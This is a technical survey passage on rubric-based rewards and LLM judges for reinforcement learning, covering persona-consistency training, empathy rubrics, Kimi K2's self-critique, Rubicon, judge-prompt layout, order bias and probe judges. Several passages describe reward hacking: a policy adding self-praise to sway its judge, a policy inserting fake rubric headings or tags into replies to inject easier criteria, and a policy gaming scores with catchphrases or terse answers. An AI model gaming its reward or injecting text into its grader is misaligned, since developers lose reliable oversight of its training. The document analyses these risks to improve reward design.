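The training reward was persona consistency, scored separately for each reply, whereas RIFL grades only the last reply. If the nurse contradicted her persona in reply 7 of 10, grading only the last reply could miss it. A single score for the whole conversation would reflect the mistake but would also lower the reward for the nine good replies. Scoring each reply separately gives 0 to reply 7 and 1 to the others.

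GRPO needs several replies to the same prompt, but once two simulated conversations diverge, their later replies no longer share the same context. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used PPO, which has an extra network that predicts the reward from the conversation so far. If we count only the current reply's reward, the advantage is that reward minus the prediction. When the network predicts 0.9, a reply that earns 0 has an advantage of −0.9, so PPO makes it less likely. A reply that earns 1 has an advantage of only 0.1.

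Turn-level rewards backfired in Ma and colleagues' training against multi-turn attacks, but they suit a persona better because any reply can break it.

### How well the judge agreed with people

Thirty annotators rated lines from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and Abdulhai and colleagues counted 4 and above as consistent. The judge agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of ratings according to the paper's tables (76.7% in its text), while the annotators agreed with one another on 72.9% (69.2% in the text). For persona consistency, the judge agreed with the annotators on 90.0% of ratings for students, 88.2% for patients and 74.6% for chat partners.

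These percentages are less reassuring than they look because the annotators had no firm shared idea of what counted as out of character. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.303 according to the tables and 0.063 according to the text. Both values are low, so even a perfect judge would have had no clear standard to match.

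Some printed verdicts are plainly wrong. The judge was supposed to answer "YES" when a line contradicted the persona. For three of one student's five lines, it explained that the line fitted the student's learning style but still answered "YES". The student's score of 0.4 is entirely due to these three errors.

In another example, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes admits to his therapist, after several questions, that he is afraid people will find out he is less put together than he pretends. The judge marks this as out of character, though a therapist might call it progress. A simulated patient trained with this reward learns never to open up, and a therapist model that trains with such patients gets no practice in helping someone change. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize such justified changes.

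### Results for the three roles

The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of simulated dialogue per role, then trained with PPO. For comparison, KTO learns from stored lines labeled as good or bad, without generating new ones.

| Role | Before training | Imitation only | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
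| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues summarize this as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%. That figure apparently comes from the 58.5% relative rise in the chat partner's consistency. The share of inconsistent replies fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

For the chat partner, little of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because imitation alone had already reached 0.980. The benefit of reinforcement learning is much clearer for the patient, where imitation made the model less consistent, probably because many patients in the dialogues it copied had slipped out of character. After PPO, the patient's score also declined less as conversations got longer, from 0.953 in 10-turn conversations to 0.877 in 60-turn ones, compared with a fall from 0.738 to 0.571 before training.

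However, the test used the same measure as the training and drew on existing personas, so it doesn't show how well the models would play new characters. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the improvement but give no separate figures for it.

The measure also rewards the absence of contradictions, which is easier to achieve than a convincing character. One simulated social work student scored a perfect 1.0 with five replies, nearly all of which repeat that food connects cultures. GPT-4o-mini graded the quality of ten post-training conversations per role. The simulated patients scored 85% for clarity but only 40% for adapting to the conversation and 35% for informativeness. There are no ratings from before training, so PPO may not have caused the low scores, but a patient who says little has few chances to contradict the persona.

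The trained model plays the user, so these results don't show whether the method would help an assistant keep a persona. A simulated patient only has to stay in character, whereas an assistant also has to be correct and useful. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, a model trained with PPO won 22.5% of comparisons, about the same as the original model's 22.9%. This suggests that the training did little general harm, but AlpacaEval doesn't test personas. The closest evidence for assistants is RIFL's improvement at following system-prompt rules, which cover much more than personas.

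### Criteria that change with the conversation

A fixed persona can be judged by the same criterion at every turn, but the right behavior for the other speaker may change during the conversation. For example, someone in distress may need comfort from a supporter first and practical help later. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, train the supporter with CARE, which writes a new rubric at every turn.

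Each rubric has three dimensions. Cognitive empathy means understanding the user's situation, affective empathy means acknowledging their feelings, and proactive empathy means helping them act. A rubric generator, a trained Qwen3-8B model, receives the conversation so far and decides on the criteria and the weight of each dimension. The reward for a reply is

r = Σ_d w_d · (average score on the criteria for dimension d)

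where the weights w_d add up to 1. Suppose a comforting reply with little practical advice scores 0.5 for cognitive, 0.9 for affective and 0.2 for proactive empathy. Early in the conversation, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it earns 0.68. Later, when the user asks what to do and the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the same scores earn only 0.43.

CARE avoids GRPO's difficulty with long conversations by sampling six replies at the same point in a dialogue. It scores all six against the same rubric. If each reply had its own, a weak reply could outscore a better one because its rubric was easier.

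The generator learned from about 1,500 example rubrics, then from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. In the second stage, it received a reward when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred reply higher. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics matched people's preference 59.4% of the time, favored the other reply 29.1% of the time, and produced ties for the rest. The untrained model's rubrics matched people's preference 49.3% of the time and favored the other reply 36.8% of the time.

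Huang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by training a small Qwen model with different rewards. The scores below come from SentientBench, which simulates users whose emotions change during a conversation:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Learned reward model, no rubric | 22.9 |
| New rubric each turn, generator trained only on examples | 28.2 |
| Fixed criteria, new weights each turn | 41.6 |
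| New criteria each turn, equal weights | 64.2 |
| New criteria and new weights each turn | 91.4 |

Rewriting the rubric isn't enough by itself. A policy trained with a generator that had learned only from examples did worse than one trained with a fixed list of six criteria and weights from the fully trained generator.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the replies during training, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table. Other judges also ranked CARE above earlier methods, but their scores varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 72% of SentientBench conversations with the stronger of CARE's two versions as successful, compared with 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for GPT-5.5. Fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology, who didn't know which model had written which reply, chose CARE's in 51.5% of three-way comparisons and each of the two rival methods' in about 24%.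 This comparison is better evidence than any of the benchmark scores, though the annotators chose between single replies and didn't talk to the model themselves.

### Kimi K2 compares its own replies

CARE uses a separate model as its judge, whereas the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its one-trillion-parameter model, K2, grade its own replies to open-ended requests such as creative writing. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, calls this method a self-critique rubric reward. K2 writes several replies to a prompt, then, as critic, compares them two at a time until it can rank them.

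The critic receives three kinds of criteria. The core rubrics describe the general style Moonshot wants:

- Clarity and relevance: the reply answers the request concisely, avoids long lists unless the user needs one, and gives a single clear answer when the user expects a choice.
- Conversational fluency and engagement: the reply keeps a natural dialogue going, adapts its tone and uses follow-up questions sparingly.
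- Objective and grounded interaction: the reply sticks to the subject, without flattering the user or commenting on the question itself.

The prescriptive rubrics are intended to prevent reward hacking. They prohibit a reply from opening with praise such as "Good question!" or explaining why it is a good reply. RIFL's policy had developed a similar habit of praising its own work. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instructions.

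Moonshot can make some of these criteria mandatory, but K2 otherwise weighs them against its own judgment of quality instead of using a fixed formula. The critic can therefore rank a concise reply lower if it is too curt for someone who is grieving. This flexibility also makes the reward harder to inspect, because a ranking doesn't show which criterion decided it.

Comparing replies also produces a winner even when every reply is poor. For example, the ban on opening praise doesn't apply to a reply's second sentence. If all the replies flatter the user there, the critic may rank either the least flattering or the most charming one first.

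### How mathematics keeps the critic up to date

As a policy changes during training, it may start to write in ways that a fixed judge has never encountered. Moonshot therefore trains the critic alongside the policy:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge from collections of human preferences.
2. During reinforcement learning, it also solves problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.
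3. These attempts, with their known outcomes, continually update the critic.
4. The updated critic ranks replies to open-ended prompts, and the rankings supply the reward.

For example, if K2 writes two solutions to an equation and only one is correct, the critic can learn to prefer that one. *Kimi K2* presents this as a way to ground subjective judgments in verifiable ones. This is plausible for factual accuracy and careful reasoning, since a critic that spots a false step in a proof may also spot one in an essay. It is less plausible for style, because a critic can't learn from equations how much sympathy is too much. Moonshot describes this transfer of skill but doesn't measure it separately.

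Like DeepSeek-V4, the model grades itself, so the judge may favor its own writing style. Verifiable problems don't correct this kind of bias.

### The cost of sounding confident

Moonshot reports that its style criteria may lead the critic to favor confident replies even when a question is ambiguous. The criteria penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and discourage replies that present several views instead of a single clear answer. As a result, K2 may overstate how certain something is.

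The Kimi K2 report attributes the penalty on disclaimers to its prescriptive rules, but the two rules it prints ban only opening praise and self-justification. Moonshot may have used other rules, or the critic may have treated "this may not be accurate" as a comment on the reply's quality and penalized it under the ban on self-justification. In the second case, a rule against boasting would have taught the model not to express uncertainty.

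In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous replies. Those votes reflect all of K2's training, so they don't isolate the effect of the style rubrics. They are a poor check on overconfidence too, since a voter who doesn't know the answer may also prefer the reply that sounds more confident.

### Rubicon: scoring a chosen style

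Moonshot mainly tells its critic which habits to avoid, while Ant Group, another Chinese technology company, tried to specify a style it wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both together, and used it to train a model called Rubicon.

One of the rubrics describes a "plain narrative" style. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

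- The voice is calm and restrained, and rooted in concrete details.
- Insights come out of experience instead of a lecture, and the reply values ordinary life.
- The language is simple and colloquial, with short sentences and specific sensory details.

The judge should value authenticity over literary polish and treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. Unlike K2's comparisons, these scores show which part of a reply's style was wrong.

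Rubicon can compute the reward as a weighted sum, but it also uses more complex aggregation rules. A veto cancels all other rewards if a reply fails a critical criterion. Saturation reduces the benefit of improving a criterion that already scores well, so the policy can't make up for a preachy tone by adding more and more sensory detail. Other rules account for how two criteria interact, or widen the differences between high scores that would otherwise be almost equal.

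The developers started with a pool of over 900,000 examples, removed those on which the base model already scored very high or very low, and trained on about 5,000. When they trained strict instruction-following and creative writing together, they saw what they call a "seesaw effect", with a loss in overall performance. They therefore trained instruction-following first, then creative and social tasks.

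| Test | Qwen3-30B before | Rubicon | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| Judgemark v2 | 56.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.4 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Collie | 35.8 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| IFScale | 54.7 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Average | 65.3 | 70.5 | 68.1 |

Rubicon beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on average, but its largest gain over its base model came on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without Judgemark, its average gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. It also lost 1.9 points on IFEval, which tests simple format rules, so training in two stages didn't entirely remove the conflict between style and instructions.

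A printed example shows how loosely a judge can apply a style rubric. Asked when in its life it has felt most alive, Rubicon titles its answer "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and begins with an alpine wind that stops whispering. This is hardly plain, colloquial language. The answer also recounts a memory that a language model doesn't have, which might please a novelist but not a user who wanted an honest answer. The rubric rewards specific sensory detail and insights from lived experience, and it has no criterion for admitting that the speaker has no such experience.

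### Losing a persona by learning mathematics

A model can also lose its character through training that has nothing to do with style. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of basing the reward only on whether the final answer is correct.

They treat each reply as a combination of a style s and a line of reasoning. In their simplified model, training on problem x changes the probability of each style to

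π_new(s) ∝ π_old(s) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s, x)]

where μ(s, x) is the chance that reasoning in style s gives the correct answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a model writes half of its solutions like a textbook, with 80% correct, and half like a kindergartener, with 20% correct. With β = 0.5, the bracket is about 6.11 for the textbook style and 2.28 for the kindergartener, so the childish style falls from 50% of solutions to 27%. The reward never mentions style, but it still filters out styles that go with wrong answers.

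PerMix-RLVR modifies this training slightly by adding a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt of each mathematics problem, while still rewarding only correct answers. Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics in several ways. They tested the resulting models on harder problems under 16 other personas, and on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark in which language models score replies from 1 to 5. Persona stability is the accuracy under the worst persona divided by the accuracy under the best.

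| Training | Accuracy with worst persona | Persona stability | PersonaGym consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Imitating solutions rewritten in a persona's style | 24.8% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| Rewarding correct answers | 34.0% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Rewarding correct answers, with mixed personas | 41.0% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Rewarding verifiably correct answers lowered the persona score by only 0.13 points, while training the model to imitate standard solutions lowered it five times as much. Mixing personas into the prompts more than reversed the loss from rewarding correct answers, probably because a solution in a kindergartener's voice was then compared with other solutions in that voice instead of textbook-style ones.

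Oh and colleagues also offer a weaker comparison as evidence of persona loss. A judge decided which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener while solving mathematics problems. It chose Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of cases and Qwen3-32B, which was trained on verifiable rewards, in 33.0%. The models come from different companies and differ in size and training data, so verifiable rewards may not explain the result.

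The controlled experiment suggests an easy precaution for developers who combine rubrics with verifiable rewards, as Moonshot does: they can put personas in their mathematics prompts. The experiment doesn't show that the model plays its characters well, because PersonaGym also uses language models as judges.

### Character or surface style?

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when a reply gets a character's job and hometown right but still sounds like a generic assistant. Each judge sees replies to the same situation, only one of which fits the persona. In the easy set, the judge has to separate opposite traits, such as high and low agreeableness. In the hard set, the two wrong replies or personas come from a different trait, so a reply written for an extravert may compete with one written for an agreeable person.

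GPT-5.4 identified the right reply in 97% of the easy groups. It gave the right reply the highest score in only 46.6% of the hard groups, even when it considered several aspects of the persona before scoring. Random guessing without ties would succeed in a third of those groups. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to judges overrating fluent, helpful replies that are out of character.

Their alternative, PRISM, scores three aspects separately: what the speaker is trying to do, how they relate to the other person, and how they use language. For each aspect, the evaluating model chooses between a description that fits the persona, a mixed or neutral one, and an opposite one. For an agreeable character's attitude to others, these might be "warm and accommodating", "generic" and "blunt". PRISM takes the probability the model gives the fitting description, much as OpenAI used the probabilities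 of "yes" and "no", and averages it over the three aspects.

| Evaluator, hard set | Right reply scored highest | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, overall score | 46.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, overall score | 40.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5, overall score | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1, overall score | 3.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 with PRISM | 60.3% | 75.9% |

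GPT-5.4 looks much weaker in the first column than in the second, which scores pairs and puts it less than two points behind PRISM. The first column counts a tie for the highest score as a failure, while the second counts a tied pair as half right. Much of GPT-5.4's apparent weakness must therefore come from ties, which are common on the five-point scale. Ties also explain Llama's 3.9%, which is far below guessing. Some of the hard cases may also be unfair, since a friendly, talkative reply can suit an extravert and an agreeable person equally well.

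Ties matter for training with GRPO, but finer scores can create a different problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the small differences are noise, the policy will still learn from them.

The third test set, taken from a benchmark of role-playing characters, gives the clearest reason to suspect that judges respond to surface style. With Llama as the evaluator, scoring language use alone identified the right reply in 79% of groups, compared with 75% for all three aspects together. With Mistral, the figures were 80% and 70%. The other two aspects helped only with Qwen. In the hard set, language use alone identified the right reply in 52% to 62% of groups, so a judge can't always rely on vocabulary and tone. Where it can, a policy could get most of the reward by using a few catchphrases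 and sentences of the right length.

Judges' verdicts also depend on details unrelated to the character. Changing the scale from five points to seven noticeably shifted the results of overall scoring. PRISM varied less from one evaluating model to another, but it needs access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Li and colleagues haven't used PRISM as a reward, so it may be less accurate when a policy is learning which phrases raise the score than it was on finished replies.

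## Where the rubric goes in the judge's prompt

Besides choosing a scoring scale, which affected Li and colleagues' results, a developer has to arrange the other parts of the judge's prompt: the instructions, the conversation, the reply, the rubric and a format for the judge's answer. Developers do this in different ways.

### Three templates

He and colleagues use the same template for training with RIFL and for scoring the AdvancedIF benchmark. Its parts come in this order:

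1. the task, which is to assess whether the reply to the user's latest message follows the user's instructions
2. the conversation history
3. the user's latest message
4. the reply
5. the rubric, written as questions
6. a form in JSON (a standard format for structured data), with one field for the answer to each question and a final "YES" or "NO" for the rubric as a whole

The latest message has its own place in the prompt because the criteria apply only to the reply to that message. The overall verdict is redundant, since software can derive it from the individual answers. Asking for it also lets the judge contradict itself by answering "no" to one question and "YES" overall. In the paper's formula, the reward depends on the individual answers.

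Gunjal and colleagues print the prompt for implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one score for the whole rubric. The system prompt describes the judge as an expert evaluator, explains the scale from 1 to 10 and gives an example of the JSON output. The user message repeats the request and then presents the question, the reply and the rubric, each between labeled tags. The judge's output must begin with a JSON object containing only the rating.

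The example rating in Gunjal and colleagues' rubric prompt is 7, while the prompts for the two comparison methods that score without a rubric use 8. A judge may tend to repeat a number it has just read. GRPO would cancel a uniform rise in scores, but if the example led the judge to give many replies in a group the same score, the policy would learn less from that group. Gunjal and colleagues don't examine whether the example had an effect.

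*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which applies rubrics to image generation, puts the rubric in the judge's system prompt, followed by the caption the images should match, the rules for comparing them and the output format. The judge then ranks two images, without ties, and explains its ranking. To create the rubric, a model that can interpret images explains why one image in a pair is better than the other, and a later step merges many such explanations into one rubric for the whole task. One rubric printed in the paper has ten themes, including lighting, anatomy and legible text.

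### System prompt or user message

Developers often train chat models to prioritize the system prompt over later messages, which is a reason to put the rubric in the system prompt and the policy's reply in the user message. The reply may contain text that influences the judge, such as the self-praise that RIFL's policy learned to add. Keeping the rubric in a separate message might help the judge distinguish it from the reply.

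None of the three papers tests this by moving the same rubric from one message to the other. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't specify which message its template belongs in. The choice may depend on how often the rubric changes. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses one rubric for a whole task, which suits a system prompt that stays nearly the same throughout training, while Gunjal and colleagues use a new rubric for every question.

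Clear boundaries between the parts of the prompt may also matter. RIFL's template introduces each part with an ordinary sentence, such as "Here are the rubrics". A policy could write that sentence in its reply and follow it with easier criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' tags mark the boundaries more clearly, but a policy can write tags too, so the software would need to remove them before adding the reply to the prompt.

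### Rubric before or after the reply

A typical language model processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of each token can't depend on later tokens. If the rubric comes first, the model processes the reply with the criteria already available. If the rubric comes last, the model can relate each criterion to the complete reply, and the criteria are close to where it writes its verdicts.

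Both arguments are plausible, and practice varies. RIFL and *Rubrics as Rewards* put the rubric after the reply, while *Auto-Rubric as Reward* puts it in the system prompt, before the caption. *Rubrics as Rewards* isn't consistent about where the grading standard goes, because its prompt for scoring against a reference answer puts the reference before the reply.

The effect of the rubric's position on computation is easier to work out. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything. With prompt caching, the software that runs the model saves the results for the beginning of one prompt and reuses them for other prompts that begin with exactly the same text. Reuse has to stop at the first difference, because the representation of every later token may depend on it.

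Suppose GRPO samples 16 rollouts for a prompt whose rubric has eight criteria. Grading the whole rubric at once takes 16 calls, and grading each criterion separately takes 128. Let the instructions and conversation take up 1,000 tokens, each reply 600 and each criterion 50. The judge then has to process this many tokens:

| Calls | Order after the conversation | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
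| 16 | whole rubric, then reply | 32,000 | 11,000 |
| 16 | reply, then whole rubric | 32,000 | 17,000 |
| 128 | one criterion, then reply | 211,200 | 78,200 |
| 128 | reply, then one criterion | 211,200 | 17,000 |

If the whole rubric comes before the reply, all 16 prompts are identical up to the reply. The judge processes the instructions, conversation and rubric once (1,400 tokens), then the 16 replies (9,600 tokens in total). If the reply comes first, the judge has to process the rubric again for every reply.

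When the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, it is better to put the criterion last, after the conversation and the reply. The eight prompts about one rollout are then identical up to the criterion, so the judge can process the conversation and reply once and reuse the result. For 16 rollouts, the 128 calls require no more input processing than 16 calls that each put the full rubric after the reply.

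These figures are best cases. If the software sends all the calls at once, the results for the shared text may not be ready in time to reuse. Commercial services usually still charge for cached text, at a reduced price. The model must process anything after the reply, such as RIFL's JSON form, in every call. The *Auto-Rubric as Reward* template puts its fixed comparison rules and output format after the caption, so the model has to process them again for each new caption. Moving them before the caption would avoid this.

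The judge's output also takes compute. If the judge writes a 40-token reason for each criterion, it produces about 5,000 tokens for the group with either method. It has to write the eight reasons one after another in a single call, but can write them at the same time in separate calls.

Comparing replies in pairs takes many judge calls for large groups, because 16 rollouts form 120 pairs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* generates only two images per prompt, so the judge needs only one call to compare them.

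### One call or many

The main argument for separate calls is accuracy. When a judge grades several criteria together, its grade on one can affect its grades on the others. For example, it might credit an elegantly written reply for a fact the reply doesn't mention. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore designed Autorubric to grade each criterion in its own call, with parallel calls to save time and prompt caching to save money. Pan and colleagues' results support this choice, since GPT-4.1 judged criteria much more accurately in separate calls on most of their test.

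If the judge grades each criterion in a separate call, each one must make sense on its own. A judge can't check whether a reply "also explains the second risk" if the first risk is named only in another criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tell their rubric writer to make every item self-contained, although their most successful method grades the whole rubric at once.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues the opposite, that a single judgment preserves the relationships between criteria. For example, an image with sharp details and poor composition may be worse than the sum of its separate scores suggests. The drawback, as with Kimi K2's rankings, is that a single judgment doesn't show which criterion decided the result.

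Autorubric also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, instead of marking it "met" or "unmet". The developer decides whether that answer counts as a failure, earns partial credit or removes the criterion from the calculation. Removing the criterion could teach a policy to write vague replies. Suppose a reply meets three criteria, fails one and is too vague for the judge to assess two others. With equal weights, it earns 3/6 if those two count as failures, but 3/4 if they are removed.

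### Reasons before verdicts

A judge's written reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* has the judge give its ranking before its explanation, so the explanation may help a developer interpret the ranking but can't improve it. Gunjal and colleagues ask for no explanation and require the output to begin with the rating, so the judge can't write one beforehand.

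RIFL's template has only a field for each answer, but He et al. trained the judge on expert gradings that begin with a reason, such as "Two paragraphs per hike are included. Hence, Yes." A judge's output therefore depends on its training as well as its prompt. A reasoning model such as o3-mini, which scores AdvancedIF, can also work through the criteria before producing the requested output.

Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason with every verdict so that developers can check the grading. They warn that a model may invent its explanation afterwards to justify the verdict, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes judges more accurate.

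### Changing the order of the options

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied how the order of the score descriptions in a rubric affects the judge's scores. Position bias may affect a judge even when it grades a single reply instead of comparing two. If the rubric describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favor a score because of its place in the list.

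To separate the effect of position from that of quality, Xu and colleagues presented every item with the five descriptions in ten orders that put each description in each position exactly twice. If a story clearly deserves a 4, an unbiased judge will pick the description of a 4 wherever it appears, so over the ten orders it will pick each position 20% of the time.

They tested six open models on four datasets containing chatbot replies, short stories and news summaries. These are the results for SummEval, the set of summaries:

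| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favored the beginning of the list and Gemma-3-27B favored the end, so no fixed order suits every judge. A larger model isn't necessarily less biased. The larger GPT-OSS model was close to neutral, but the larger Gemma model was more biased than the smaller one.

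Xu and colleagues repeated the test with the rubric shortened to two of its descriptions, the case most relevant to yes-or-no criteria. Averaged over the datasets, Gemma-3-27B's bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the split was only about 52% to 48%. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five options, so reducing a scale to two options doesn't reliably reduce the bias.

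### Changing the order of the criteria

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues had judges score several criteria in one call, without explanations, and changed the order of the criteria. This setup is closer to RIFL's single call, although the judges gave scores from 1 to 5 instead of yes-or-no answers. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

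The difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest single difference was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. When the same model scored how engaging stories were, its scores were 0.52 points above its average if that criterion came first and 0.25 below if it came fourth.

If an order effect shifted every reply's score by the same amount, GRPO would cancel it. An effect that varies between replies is more serious because it can change which reply scores highest.

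Xu and colleagues looked for such changes by ranking four answers to each prompt in two ways. One ranking averaged each answer's scores across the ten orders of the score options, and the other averaged ten scores from one fixed order. The top-ranked answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with the nearly neutral GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it differed on 21% to 38%.

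Some of these changes may come from ties. At the setting used, the judges' repeated readings were almost identical, so the fixed order usually produced whole-number scores, and two answers could easily tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties, so the percentages may overstate how often a clearly preferred answer lost first place. Breaking a tie still matters for training, because it makes equal rewards unequal.

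### What reduces order effects

Averaging over different orders helped, mainly for strongly biased judges. It measurably improved the correlation with people's ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and human-rated dataset, by up to 0.083. It didn't matter whether the orders were balanced or random. Three orders provided about two-thirds of the available gain, and five provided about 85%. Repeating the same order ten times provided only 8%, so the benefit came from varying the order.

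Changes to the wording were less effective. Xu and colleagues measured the strength of the position preference under several versions of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Strength relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Describe the options in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Tell the judge to ignore their order | 0.99 |
| Have the judge score again after seeing its first score | 0.94 |
| Have the judge check step by step | 0.92 |
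| Add worked reference points for both ends of the scale | 0.66 |

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* also tells its judge to ignore the order of the two images. With the automatically written rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 92.2% of pairs in a benchmark's original order, but on 64.4% when the images were swapped. With a rubric whose writer had seen example preferences selected by people, the figures were 95.2% and 86.3%. In both studies, concrete examples helped more than an instruction to be fair.

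During training, the *Auto-Rubric as Reward* judge compares each pair of images in only one order. The order in which the policy produces two images is unrelated to their quality, so position bias probably adds noise to the reward without favoring a particular style. But two images from the same policy may be about equally good, and then position could easily decide the winner.

Xu and colleagues trained no models, so they don't show how much order effects harm a policy or how yes-or-no checklists perform in training. They also didn't compare a rubric in the system prompt with one in the user message. Averaging scores over three orders would raise the number of judge calls in the earlier example from 16 to 48. Shuffling the rubric once for each prompt and using that order for all 16 rollouts would add no calls. The judge would then use the same order for every reply in a group, no criterion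 would always come first, and the software could still cache the rubric. Order could still affect some replies more than others, and the method would need to be tested in training.

### Small judges that don't write a verdict

Another way to reduce the cost is to use a much smaller judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each call contained a question, a reply and one criterion. They obtained the judgment in three ways:

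- **Written verdict:** the model writes "Yes" or "No".
- **Token probabilities:** the software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, much as OpenAI's rule-based rewards did.
- **Probe:** a small classifier estimates whether the reply meets the criterion from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt.

The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Xie and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only the probe, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers. The training run described below required 3,766 verdicts on 500 replies, which cost about $2.43.

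They also resolved the confusion over pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics by presenting every pitfall as something to avoid and giving it a positive weight, so that "yes" always meant the reply had done well.

The table compares each judge's verdicts with GPT-4o's on science questions held out of training. The score is the average of the F1 for met criteria and the F1 for unmet criteria, where 1 means perfect agreement.

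| Size of judge | Written verdict | Token probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

When the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote its verdicts, most of its mistakes were accepting replies that didn't meet the criterion. In one example, the criterion required the reply to name nuclear fusion as the main source of energy in stars and explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The reply named fusion but left out the explanation. The model wrote "Yes", but the probe correctly rejected the reply.

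This comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and the unmodified models were not. Xie and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write such verdicts, which raised its score from 0.443 to 0.708. This is still well below the probe's 0.835, so training alone doesn't explain the probe's advantage. Small models apparently represent more about whether a reply meets a criterion than appears in their written answers.

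### From better verdicts to a better policy

Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, sampling four rollouts for each science question. They changed only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded the trained policies on 100 other questions, using the weighted share of criteria met:

| Judge during training | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
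| Probe, 0.6 billion | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Written verdict, 8 billion | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The small probe clearly worked as a reward, but its lead over the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote verdicts is uncertain. The intervals overlap, and they reflect only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, so training with the probe could fit the policy to GPT-4o's particular preferences. In a blind comparison, human annotators on the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, but they didn't compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

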